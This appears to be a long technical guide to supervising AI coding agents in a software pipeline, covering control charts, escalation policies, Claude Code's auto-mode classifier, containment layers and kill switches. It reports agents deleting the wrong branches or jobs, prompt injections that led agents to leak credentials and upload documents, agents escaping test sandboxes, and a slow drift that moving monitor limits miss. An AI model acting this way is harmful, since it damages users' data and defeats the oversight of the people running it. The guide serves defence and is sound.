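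If chance alone had distributed the mistakes, each driver would have made about four, and hardly any would have made 12 or more. Seven drivers did, and they accounted for 18% of the total. Another 41 drivers made 5 to 11 mistakes each, about half the total, which Deming attributed to the system. One of those 41 received a letter blaming him for something only management could change. Deming advised management to check whether the seven had difficult routes or unusually high mileage before criticising them, and they did.

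The equivalent of the warning letter for an agent might be a line in its prompt telling it never to make mistakes. The line may have some effect on the model, but it resembles the "zero defects" posters, which Deming considered empty words until management worked on common causes. Like the seven drivers, an agent with an unusual number of failures may have had the hardest tasks, so the team should check this before it replaces the model.

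A company cannot pass its responsibility to the agent either. Willis cites Air Canada, which tried and failed to blame its chatbot for giving a bereaved customer wrong information about a refund. Willis concludes that a company or another legal entity will always have to answer for what its AI does. Deming would have placed responsibility with management, because managers choose the tools, the tests and the permissions.

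Fear makes failures harder to see. Deming wrote that "fear invites wrong figures" and described an inspector who kept the recorded share of defects below 10% to protect the jobs of 300 people. An engineer whose department has promised large savings from agents has a similar reason to record a failed change as a minor correction. Willis recommends the blameless post-mortem, a review that looks for faults in the system without naming a culprit. He recalls a Facebook developer saying that new employees who broke the system on their first day had done their job and the company had failed to do its own.

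Numerical quotas distort the work as well as the figures. Chapman's *Are Deming-Led Organizations Better Able to Take Advantage of AI?* (2026) applies this to Klarna, a payments company that replaced about 700 customer service workers with AI agents. The time to resolve a query fell from 11 minutes to 2, but complaints rose, and Klarna later tried to hire people back. The details are second-hand, because Chapman takes the story from a commentator's video. His broader claim, that companies run on Deming's ideas will adopt AI more sensibly, is a hypothesis. But the case shows how a target can do harm even when fear plays no part.

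### Model updates, attackers and disasters

Deming wrote that a process has an identity only while it is in statistical control. A model update can end that state, and the shop then needs time to learn the new average failure rate. If 3% of 1,600 changes fail over the next four weeks, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 2% to 4%.

A team can get an answer sooner by running a fixed set of tasks before and after each update. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes a similar method, which stores the distribution of a model's responses to known prompts and measures how far later responses depart from it. A team can use this to detect that the model's behaviour has changed, but not whether the change is an improvement.

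The team could also update the limits using the agents' recent results. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested this in a simulation. Five agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, and the correct answers to ten of them changed over time. With fixed limits, the chart repeatedly raised alarms as the agents learned the new answers, but it raised few when the limits were continually updated from the last 200 rounds.

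Helm and colleagues then had one agent replace its answers with a fixed, useless reply increasingly often, up to 75% of the time. When this change took 10 rounds, the moving limits detected it clearly. When it took 800, the limits moved along with it and mostly missed it, while the other agents became steadily less accurate. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off, though they prove only that moving limits are vulnerable. The simulated agents answered questions and did not change software, but the problem would be the same in a pipeline. A reasonable compromise is to keep the limits fixed until a named person approves new ones, so that a slow decline cannot automatically become the standard.

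Neither a control chart nor a clean record can predict attacks, because an attacker chooses when and how to act. If an instruction planted in a bug report makes the agent leak a password, the leak appears on the chart as just one failure in 400 changes. Protection has to come from limits on what the agent can read and send.

The chart is most misleading when a single failure is a disaster. Suppose the agents' only failure in a week is deleting the production database. One failure in 400 is 0.25%, which is below the lower limit of 0.4%, so the chart shows an unusually good week.

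A separate count of severe failures would avoid this absurdity. Baudin argues that if a supplier normally has three defective parts in a million, even one defect in a new batch of 1,000 is strong evidence that something has changed. The customer should report it and inspect everything until the supplier has recovered. In the same way, a team should treat the first deletion of production data as a signal, stop that kind of action and investigate, although this rule takes effect only after the damage.

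Deming also argued that a manufacturer has exercised due care, even if an occasional defective item reaches a customer, when it keeps its process in control and can produce charts and records of its action on both kinds of cause. The shop could reasonably make this defence for a mislabelled bug report, but not for the database, because it could have withheld permission to delete it.

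## When the agent must stop and ask: escalation policies

Deming's methods deal with actions in bulk, through failure rates and average costs. A team also needs a rule for each action an agent is about to take, such as deleting a branch that may belong to somebody else. Escalation means passing the decision about whether to go ahead to a person or a stricter check before the agent acts. An escalation policy sets out when the agent must do this, who decides, and what happens if nobody answers.

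### Asking, blocking and notifying

GitLab's settings for agent tools separate escalation from blocking. "Always Ask" holds a tool call until a person approves it, while "Always Deny" blocks the tool and hides it from the agent, so no one receives a request. Blocking suits actions that are never justified, or so rare that a person can do them instead. Asking for approval suits actions that are appropriate only in some circumstances, such as a production release.

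*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a default for each of 28 kinds of action. These defaults require an agent to ask before deploying to production or writing to the production database, but they block permanent deletions and destructive database statements outright.

A notification arrives after the agent has acted. If the online shop's agent deletes 14 branches and then posts a list of them, a developer can restore the ones she needs, as long as she reads the message while copies still exist. A notification doesn't help if the agent has published a password.

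A human in the loop approves each action beforehand. A human on the loop watches the agent and can intervene, which protects the company only if she can notice a mistake and stop it before it does harm. Because there may be nobody watching in a pipeline, GitLab wants the agent's work there reviewed either before the action, through tool approvals, or immediately afterwards, through an audit trail. Only tool approvals count as escalation, because they require the agent to ask before it acts.

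### What a policy has to specify

A policy needs a trigger, a recipient, the information the recipient sees, a time limit, and a default for when nobody answers. The shop might write these two entries:

| | Delete branches in the shared repository | Release a version to production |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The request does not name the branches | Every release |
| Recipient | The developer who asked; for a colleague's branch, the colleague | The release manager, then a deputy |
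| Information | Each branch, its owner, its last commit and any unmerged work | The version, the approved change, the test results and the rollback plan |
| Time limit | End of the working day | 30 minutes each |
| No answer | The branches stay | The current version stays in production |

The easiest triggers to enforce are those based on the type of action. Microsoft's approval list includes production deployments and passwords. Microsoft also wants agents' changes to pipeline configuration to go through the usual reviews, and it doesn't want any agent to create an exemption from company policy by itself. But a list of action types doesn't catch an ordinary action on the wrong target, so a policy also needs to require the agent to stop and ask when the target is in doubt.

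The person the agent asks needs both the authority to decide and the relevant knowledge. The developer knows what she meant by her request, but only her colleague knows whether he still needs his branch. A question sent to a channel with thirty members may go unanswered because everyone expects someone else to answer.

GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* advises users to check that an agent's commands and file operations match what they intended. They can do this only if the approval request shows the exact command and its targets, not just the agent's summary. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the text its automatic reviewer sees, because a model can generate a persuasive justification for a bad action. Such a justification could also persuade a tired engineer.

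Approvals need a time limit, just as requests do. If the release manager approves a version at nine and another team changes the database at noon, the conditions under which she approved it have changed. An approval should also cover only the action the approver saw, so approval to delete 14 branches doesn't extend to a fifteenth.

If nobody answers a request for approval, the agent should usually treat it as denied. Unless somebody sets another mode, an unattended run of Claude Code denies every call that needs approval and that no rule or program has approved, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes* (November 2026 edition of its documentation). But if payments are failing and the agent needs permission to roll back, waiting for an answer prolongs the outage. The shop's permission table avoids this by approving the rollback in advance.

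### "Clean up old branches" and "cancel my job"

Both requests appear in Anthropic's log of incidents with its own agents, and each time the agent filled in a detail that the user had left out. In the first case, the agent listed the remote branches and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern it had chosen. In the second, it searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

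When a developer asks an agent to clean up old branches, "old" could refer to a branch's age or to whether it has been merged, and "clean up" could cover her own copies, the shared repository or both. Deleting her local copy of a merged branch loses nothing, but deleting a colleague's unmerged branch could lose weeks of work. The agent can narrow the question with read-only commands before asking her. If it finds 11 merged branches that belong to her and three unmerged ones that belong to others, it can ask her to confirm deleting the 11 and leave the other three alone.

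When a user tells an agent to "cancel my job", whether it should ask first depends on how many jobs she has running. If she has one, the agent should cancel it without asking, because it's clear which job she means. If she has two, the agent should ask which one. If she has none, the closest match belongs to someone else, and the agent needs the owner's approval to cancel it, even if she confirms the request.

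A workable rule is that the agent asks when two reasonable readings of a request lead to different results and nobody could fully undo the wrong one. If it asked about every ambiguity, people would stop reading its questions.

The user's reply to the agent can also be vague. To clear a blocked action in Claude Code, the user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, permission to force-push (overwrite a branch's history) isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. Anthropic treats an approval as covering one action unless the user grants it as a standing permission.

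### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode, in which a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user, is a useful example because Anthropic has published both its design and some of its error rates. Leaving aside a few exceptions, an action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the rules that the user or the company has written, which can allow an action, refuse it or force a question. It first sets aside rules broad enough to allow any code.
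2. Tools on a built-in safe list, such as those for reading and searching files, run without review. So do edits to files inside the project, because people can review those through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside systems, goes to the second model, called the classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
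4. If the first stage blocks the action, a second stage examines the same input again and reasons about it before it decides.
5. If the second stage blocks it too, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without getting around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Approving the action restarts auto mode.

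According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code notifies the user of each blocked action and lets her approve a retry. But blocks don't pause auto mode until the sixth step. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because frequent false alarms would make long tasks impractical.

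The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, so instructions planted in a web page or file don't reach it. Without those results, it also can't check whether the agent found a job's number in a search or made it up, and it may not have information on who owns the job.

A user can also set a condition in the conversation, such as telling the agent to wait for her review before deploying. The classifier then blocks deployments until she lifts the condition. But the condition is only an instruction, as Jason Lemkin's code freeze on Replit was, and it is lost if Claude Code drops her message when shortening a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

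The limit on repeated blocks matters because every new attempt is another chance for the classifier to miss. If each dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of being missed, an agent would get at least one through 43% of the time with three attempts and 98% of the time with twenty. Real attempts are not independent, since the classifier will probably classify similar commands alike, but more attempts still carry more risk.

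When no person was present, the first version of auto mode ended the run at either limit. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue, according to Anthropic's documentation. This helps with long overnight jobs, but it removes the final stop when nobody is watching. A team that runs the agent in a pipeline should add its own limit, for example by having the pipeline end the job and notify an engineer after the third refusal.

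### How well people review permission prompts

After approving many harmless requests, people tend to approve the next one without reading it. This is called approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. The company suspects that many users click through the prompts by reflex.

These two figures are weak evidence of that. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. And users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", so many rejections may be requests for a better plan.

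Anthropic commissioned a more informative experiment, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

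Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The full comparison follows from these numbers:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. They caught only about 5% of what the classifier missed.

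Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would explain the fall, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, unless the vendor chose at random when to plant the command. Anthropic does not mention whether it did.

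The setting probably made people careless as well. The testers were working on code that wasn't their own and would have lost nothing if a command had deleted it. An engineer with access to her employer's customer records has more reason to read the prompt. The comparison also omits how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier each blocked. Anthropic published the result in an article explaining why it was making auto mode the default.

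Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm (at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database) that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

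These percentages do not show how often harm occurs in ordinary sessions, because the sample contains only flagged ones. Users also were not randomly assigned to a mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's article about three customers, describes an engineer who leaves auto mode and checks each tool call himself whenever he works on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more production accidents simply because they contain more production work. Auto mode may still explain part of the gap, but this comparison cannot show how much.

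### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier missed about nine of the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test, or 17%, so the true miss rate for such actions could reasonably be between 9% and 30%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate is more certain because it comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 calls would include ten dangerous ones. The classifier would block about eight of those and about 40 harmless calls, so five of every six blocks would be mistaken. This is a good reason to have the agent try another way first. If a reviewer had to decide on every block, they would soon learn that most were mistakes.

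In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on much harder cases. They wrote 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Many were vague, and each test environment contained similar-looking items that the user had not authorised the agent to touch. The agents attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode let through 115 of the unsafe changes (81%).

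Anthropic wrote in an engineering article that auto mode would stop an agent from deleting old branches or cancelling the wrong job. In the test, auto mode let through 17 of 22 unsafe actions on branches and 17 of 32 on jobs. Across the whole test, some unsafe actions got through because file edits skip the classifier. When an agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them instead. But the classifier also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did review.

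Ji and colleagues warn against comparing this with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be ambiguous, while Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work. They tested one model in artificial environments in April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the product. Another model judged most of the results, although a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. The test still shows that the classifier's error rate depends heavily on the work, so a team cannot assume that 17% applies to its own vague requests.

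The classifier also had trouble telling what the user had authorised. It was more likely to flag a command with many targets than one that precisely deleted a single item belonging to a colleague. On production requests, it blocked 35% of the safe actions, compared with 9% elsewhere, but still missed 75% of the unsafe ones. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation of risky actions that the user may have authorised, rather than refusing them. A person can often settle such a case in seconds because she knows which jobs are hers.

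### The break-even when reviewers miss faults

Deming's break-even rate depends on the share of faults reviewers catch. With the shop's figures of $20 per review and $1,000 per fault, the rate is 2% if reviewers catch every fault. If they catch only 13.6%, as the testers did, it rises to $20 / (0.136 × $1,000), or about 15%. At the agents' failure rate of 3%, reviewing all 400 changes a week would cost $8,000 and prevent about $1,600 of losses.

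This is only an illustration, because the testers glanced at commands and did not review code. At the shop's labour costs, a $20 review takes about ten minutes, and a reviewer who spends that long on a change should catch more than 13.6% of the faults. A three-second glance costs about ten cents. Even if it catches only 13.6%, it pays for itself when more than one action in about 1,400 would cause a $1,000 loss. So permission prompts can be worth having even if people read them badly, as long as the shop doesn't pay for or rely on careful review when it is getting only a glance.

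People may also catch a smaller share of faults when the agent asks more often. If fatigue caused the fall from 17% to 5%, a person who gets a few well-chosen requests would be more than three times as likely to catch a dangerous one as a person who has already seen 50. With a filter that forwarded only 30% of the dangerous actions, a reviewer would then catch about as many of them as if she saw every request. Most sensible filters should forward more than that.

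### How much review a team can supply

Agents also increase the amount of work that needs review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that he wanted twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company had roughly met that target. It produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load doubled.

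The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

Commented reviews fell as a share of pull requests, but pull requests grew so much that the total number of commented reviews must have risen by about two-thirds. This suggests that the reviewers had not become lazier. The company seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra pull requests were approved without comment or left to automated reviewers.

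The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and follow-up fixes showed no clear increase. This could mean that much of the lost review had been unnecessary. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools, and its reviewers checked code rather than requests to act on a live system.

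Open-source projects show even less review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 pull requests by agents in popular repositories, though maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agents' pull requests merge several times faster than people's, with less discussion. At the company, however, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get through review than other changes by the same authors. Agents may therefore slow the review queue at a company that expects its engineers to review each other's work.

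A team can plan its escalation policy around this limit. Careful ten-minute reviews of all 400 weekly changes would take the shop's engineers 67 hours. If they can spare 20 hours, they can review 120 changes, and the policy should determine which ones, starting with changes to the payment code, the database structure and the pipeline's configuration. He et al. similarly advise companies to set targets for the amount and thoroughness of review, decide in advance which changes can merge without a person, and track code that people no longer read.

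### Which decisions to leave to people

The best argument for human approval is that people have information that the agent and the classifier lack. The release manager may know that the finance team is sending invoices tonight, or that a colleague is about to show a customer the staging site. She can also refuse for a reason that nobody thought to write into a rule. If the action goes wrong, the company will have to explain who allowed it, which is easier when a named person made the decision.

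Anthropic's experiment does not refute this argument, because it measured people clicking through a long series of prompts about code they did not own. It is weak evidence about a release manager who gets two requests a week, each with the version, the test results and a rollback plan. No comparable study seems to have measured release managers in that position, so the case for relying on them is an inference from how the two situations differ.

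Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even in the article announcing auto mode as the default. The customers Vorwerck interviewed set similar limits, and two of the engineers also keep control of messages to other people, such as reviews of a colleague's code. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their accounts show that the arrangement is practical but not how common it is.

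The shop could sensibly let the agent read and edit within its project, send other routine commands to a classifier, and have a person decide on production releases, cases of unclear ownership, and actions whose losses could exceed the company's ceiling. Actions that nobody should approve in a hurry, such as deleting the customer database, belong on the blocked list.

The team then has to check whether the requests are useful. GitLab recommends counting how often a tool approval pauses an action and how often the pause leads someone to block or change it. If people have approved the last 500 requests of one kind unchanged, either the requests are unnecessary or nobody is reading them. The team cannot tell which from the approval rate, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reviewers with a long queue may approve familiar actions quickly. If the rates of unchanged approvals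 and rollbacks are both rising, it treats that as a reason not to give the agent more authority.

A team can also use the method of Anthropic's experiment to measure its own approvers. It could occasionally send an approver a request for a dangerous action that would not run even if she approved it. After 40 such tests, the team would know roughly what share of dangerous requests its approvers catch. It should tell them beforehand that such tests happen and keep individual results out of performance reviews, because people who fear failing a test may start refusing everything.

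## Containment: limiting what a wrong action can reach

Approvers and classifiers both let some dangerous actions through. Containment means technical limits that still hold when this happens. These limits determine what an agent can reach if its permissions allowed too much or it got around them.

Suppose the online shop's agent has permission to delete temporary files after a build. It takes the folder's name from a setting that is empty, and its command deletes everything the account can reach. On a developer's laptop, that could include her other projects. Ableidinger (2026) points out in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* that an agent there typically inherits the developer's network access, files and credentials. In a container that holds only a copy of the repository, the same command deletes only that copy.

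Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives an example of why supervision isn't enough. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt telling it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Checks that compare an agent's actions with the user's request could not catch this, because the user had made the request. Blocking outgoing traffic or keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't read them would have prevented the leak, whoever wrote the prompt.

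### What each layer stops

A team can combine several limits, and each leaves a different gap.

| Layer | Damage it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Container or virtual machine | Changes to the host machine and its other programs | Actions on outside systems through the agent's credentials |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Leaks, and contact with systems outside the task | Misuse of the addresses that remain open |
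| Disposable environment | Altered files that would affect later runs | Commits, packages and messages that have already left |
| Separate production account | Mistakes in staging that would hit live data | Mistakes by an agent that holds production credentials |
| Spending and rate limits | Runaway loops and mass deletions | One huge action that counts as a single request |
| Protected backups | Permanent loss of data | Leaks, and the loss of work done since the last backup |

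Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A flaw in the kernel may therefore let a program break out of its container. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Google's gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products under their default settings. They checked how many of 14 system features associated with past kernel attacks a program inside could reach. It could reach 5 with gVisor, 11 with the ordinary container product, and 7, 11 and 12 with the three microVMs. A program that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it, and an attacker who does so in a microVM may gain only the guest's kernel. The researchers also decline to combine their measures into a ranking. Still, the differences among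 the microVMs show that a team can't choose a product by its type alone.

A team can limit an agent's network access without predicting its behaviour. A CNCF post (2026) describes how its writer began building such limits after a conference attendee refused to put an agent on his network because "we don't know what that thing really does". Teams can often use equipment they already have. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, the Gartner analyst Meghan Hollis says ordinary firewall rules and network segmentation can make a sandbox, and a security manager describes limiting his agents to specific ports on a specific target.

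The usual method is to block all traffic except to a list of permitted addresses. Anthropic learned that each entry permits every function available at that address. Its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, had to be able to contact Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to somebody else's account on that service, and the traffic passed because the address was on the list. Anthropic now checks whose credential each request carries as well as where it is going. The shop has the same problem if it opens a code-hosting site so that its agent can download libraries, because the agent may be able to publish files there too. An internal server that only supplies approved downloads would be safer.

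A disposable environment exists for one run and then disappears. InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* recommends this kind of isolation, with a separate job for each run. Isolation matters more for agents than for scripts, because an instruction planted in an agent's saved notes can steer every later session. The team also has to make sure that nothing else carries over between runs. If all jobs write to one build cache, a bad file there remains after the container that produced it is gone.

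Separate production accounts limit which cloud resources an agent can reach, much as containers limit which files it can reach. In *Zero Trust for Agentic Pipelines That Touch Cloud Production*, Patel (2026) recommends confining agents to named cloud projects and accounts, blocking access to high-risk production environments by default, and limiting the types of resource agents can manage. For instance, an agent might manage firewall groups but have no access to the identity service that assigns roles.

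Rate limits give people time to notice a mistake. If an agent that deletes old test accounts starts deleting the wrong ones, at a limit of 20 an hour, and an engineer notices after three hours, the shop has lost 60 accounts. Without the limit, it could lose all of them in seconds. The limit has to count deleted accounts rather than requests, because one database command can delete a whole table. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks, and describes agents that keep replanning and passing unclear subtasks to each other until they strain the system. A spending cap helps against such loops, but cloud charges can take hours to appear, so the shop should also cap the number of servers an agent can start.

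Backups need protection from the agent as well as from disk failures. If the agent's role can delete both the database and its backups, one mistake can destroy both. The shop should keep copies in a separate account where the agent's credentials can't alter or remove them, and practise restoring from them.

Layers of containment add protection only if one can fail without the others failing too. For example, an agent with an administrator's token in its container could access the production account, lift the spending cap and delete the backups.

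### WebAssembly and eBPF

In the Pop Goes the Stack interview, Willis suggests WebAssembly (WASM) or eBPF as possible containment for an agent with read or write authority, but he doesn't explain either. They do different jobs, and only WebAssembly provides an isolated environment.

WebAssembly is a compact format for programs, first designed for web browsers. A WebAssembly program runs inside another program, called the host, and has its own area of memory. It can't open a file or a network connection unless the host supplies a function for doing so. If the host gives it access to one folder, that is the only folder it can use. This works much like Hardy's capabilities.

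WebAssembly is a good fit for small tools that an agent calls, such as one that converts a report from one format to another. It suits a whole build less well, because shells, package managers and test suites generally expect a full operating system, and many would need changes to run. WebAssembly also won't stop a program from deleting customer records if the host gives it a function that does so.

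eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the Linux kernel, which first checks that they are safe to run. They then run whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a program starting, a file opening or a packet leaving the machine. Some only record the event. Others can refuse it, so a team could use eBPF to stop an agent's process from contacting any machine except the build server.

eBPF doesn't isolate the agent. Without a container or virtual machine, the agent still uses the host's kernel and any files that no rule protects. An agent with full administrative rights on the host might also be able to remove the rules. It makes sense to run the agent in a container or virtual machine and use eBPF to watch and restrict what happens there.

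Neither technology helps much when the agent's credentials permit a harmful action on a remote system. If an agent asks a cloud provider to delete a database, the local kernel handles an ordinary encrypted connection to an approved address. Only the cloud account's permissions and the backups can limit the loss.

### Releasing a change to a few users first

Containment can apply to a change as well as to the agent that wrote it. In a staged release, also called a canary release, the pipeline gives the new version to a small share of users and widens the share only while agreed measurements stay within limits. Programmers can also put a change behind a feature flag, a switch that turns it on for chosen users. Rao, in *Guardrails for GenAI*, recommends both for riskier changes and advises teams to choose the measurements and stop conditions before deployment. He runs a software-testing company,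 but the advice is conventional.

Suppose the agent's change to the payment service charges customers twice. The shop has 100,000 customers a day, each of whom pays once, and every refund costs it $5 in fees and staff time. If the pipeline sends 1% of customers to the new version and rolls back automatically before widening the release, the loss is at most

0.01 × 100,000 × $5 = $5,000

compared with $500,000 if everyone had received the change. The smaller figure is below the shop's $10,000 ceiling for losses that an agent may risk without approval. The shop still has to refund up to 1,000 customers.

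This works only if the monitoring detects the fault. A double charge causes no server errors, because both payments succeed. Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (2026), an interview with Ariel Assaraf of the monitoring company Coralogix, warns that an agent's requests can all return success codes and still do harm. The shop therefore needs a check that compares charges with orders.

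A rare fault can also go unnoticed in a small first group. If it affects one customer in 5,000, there is an 82% chance that none of the first 1,000 encounters it. The pipeline would then release the change to everyone, and the fault would affect about 20 customers. That is tolerable if it charges them twice, but perhaps not if it leaks their bank details.

Staged release gives no such protection to anything all users share. Suppose the new version includes a migration (a change to the database's structure) that deletes the column of tax-exemption numbers. Only 1,000 customers use the new version, but the database serves all 100,000, so everyone with a number in that column loses it. Rolling back restores the old code but not the data, and the old code may then fail without the column. So the deletion should not be part of the release. Edits to the pipeline's own rules and changes to a shared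 password have the same reach.

### Isolation has to be tested

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents had reached outside systems from test environments meant to be isolated, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

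These incidents are poor evidence of how often a delivery agent would do this. They came from security tests, which reward persistence, and Anthropic had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards for them. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. But the lesson Anthropic drew applies to any team with a sandbox. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. It now wants that configuration verified before every evaluation, with outgoing connections closed by default except the one to the model.

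A script that tries to open a forbidden connection would find an open route out of a sandbox at once, while watching normal runs could easily miss it. Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. At that rate, a team that watched 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The shop can run such a script inside the runner before each job. The script would try to load an outside page, connect to the production database and delete a dummy file from the backup store, and the job would not start if any attempt succeeded. For its security evaluations, Anthropic also asks partners to have the model itself look for a way out, under close supervision and without internet access. Assaraf's company tests its controls with disguised commands and with several routes to the same forbidden result, and a control passes only if nothing outside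 changes.

The parts a company builds itself deserve the most testing. Anthropic found that the standard virtual machines and system filters held across its products, but the network proxy it built itself failed.

In SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure*, the security executive Ram Varadarajan argues that verification can show that a system fails but can't certify in advance what a model will never attempt. This is a reason to use several layers of containment and to repeat the tests when the model or the configuration changes. The tests are still worth running because a simple one can find a wrong firewall rule.

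### What tight containment costs

An agent that can't reach the package registry can't replace a missing library, and an agent without production data may be unable to reproduce a customer's bug. Someone then has to widen the limits or do the work by hand. If that takes two days every time, developers will be tempted to run the agent on their own laptops, where it has far more access.

Strict isolation can also make a product worse. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine, so users couldn't use the product at all when the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's control loop outside and left code execution inside, which it says had little effect on security. Customers' security teams also found that their monitoring software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets them export event logs afterwards but concedes that this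 is not live monitoring.

Isolation software needs regular updates too. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that developers of the underlying software usually released fixes on the day a flaw became public, but products built on it took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt them. Buyers may struggle to check this themselves. Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust those products.

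But a contained agent needs less supervision. By Anthropic's own figures, permission prompts fell by 84% when it added a sandbox to Claude Code that confined changes to the project folder and closed the network by default. The saving could be substantial. Suppose upkeep takes four hours a month, or $480 at the shop's labour costs, and each prompt takes ten cents' worth of somebody's time. The sandbox then pays for itself if developers would otherwise see about 5,700 prompts a month, or roughly six per working day for each of 50 developers. A company with three developers would need another reason to use one, such as preventing a loss it couldn't afford.

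The strictness of the limits should depend on what the agent can damage and who is watching it. Anthropic matches isolation to the user's ability to judge the agent's actions, so developers get a lighter sandbox than office workers who can't read shell commands. By the same reasoning, an unattended agent in a pipeline needs the stronger sandbox. The shop can reduce the inconvenience by recording every blocked connection and reviewing the list weekly. If the agent keeps failing to reach the same legitimate library server, an engineer can add the library it needs to the internal server without giving the agent access to the rest of the internet.

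## Kill switches: stopping an agent safely

Containment limits what an agent can reach, but an agent making wrong changes will continue within those limits until something stops it. A kill switch is a control outside the agent that ends its ability to act. Ending the agent's program is not enough, because work the agent has already requested continues in other systems.

### What keeps running after the process ends

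Suppose the online shop's agent is moving 40 small services to a new version of a library. An engineer sees that the new version breaks logins and ends the agent's process. By then the agent has merged 12 changes, of which seven are in production, two are being deployed and three are queued. The pipeline still deploys the other five, because a deployment doesn't depend on the process that requested it. A subagent on another machine still has a valid token and merges one more change. Then the scheduler, which restarts any job that crashes, starts the agent again.

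A team can stop an agent's work in six ways, and each leaves something running or unrepaired.

| Kind of stop | What it ends | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | New steps, until someone resumes the agent | Valid credentials and queued jobs |
| End the process | The agent's own program | Tokens, subagents elsewhere, queued jobs |
| Revoke credentials | New requests to systems that check for revocation | Jobs that run with the pipeline's own token |
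| Cancel queued jobs | Work that has not started | Work in progress |
| Quarantine | Contact between the agent's machine and other systems | Requests that those systems have already accepted |
| Roll back | The effects of finished changes, where people can reverse them | The agent's ability to make the same changes again |

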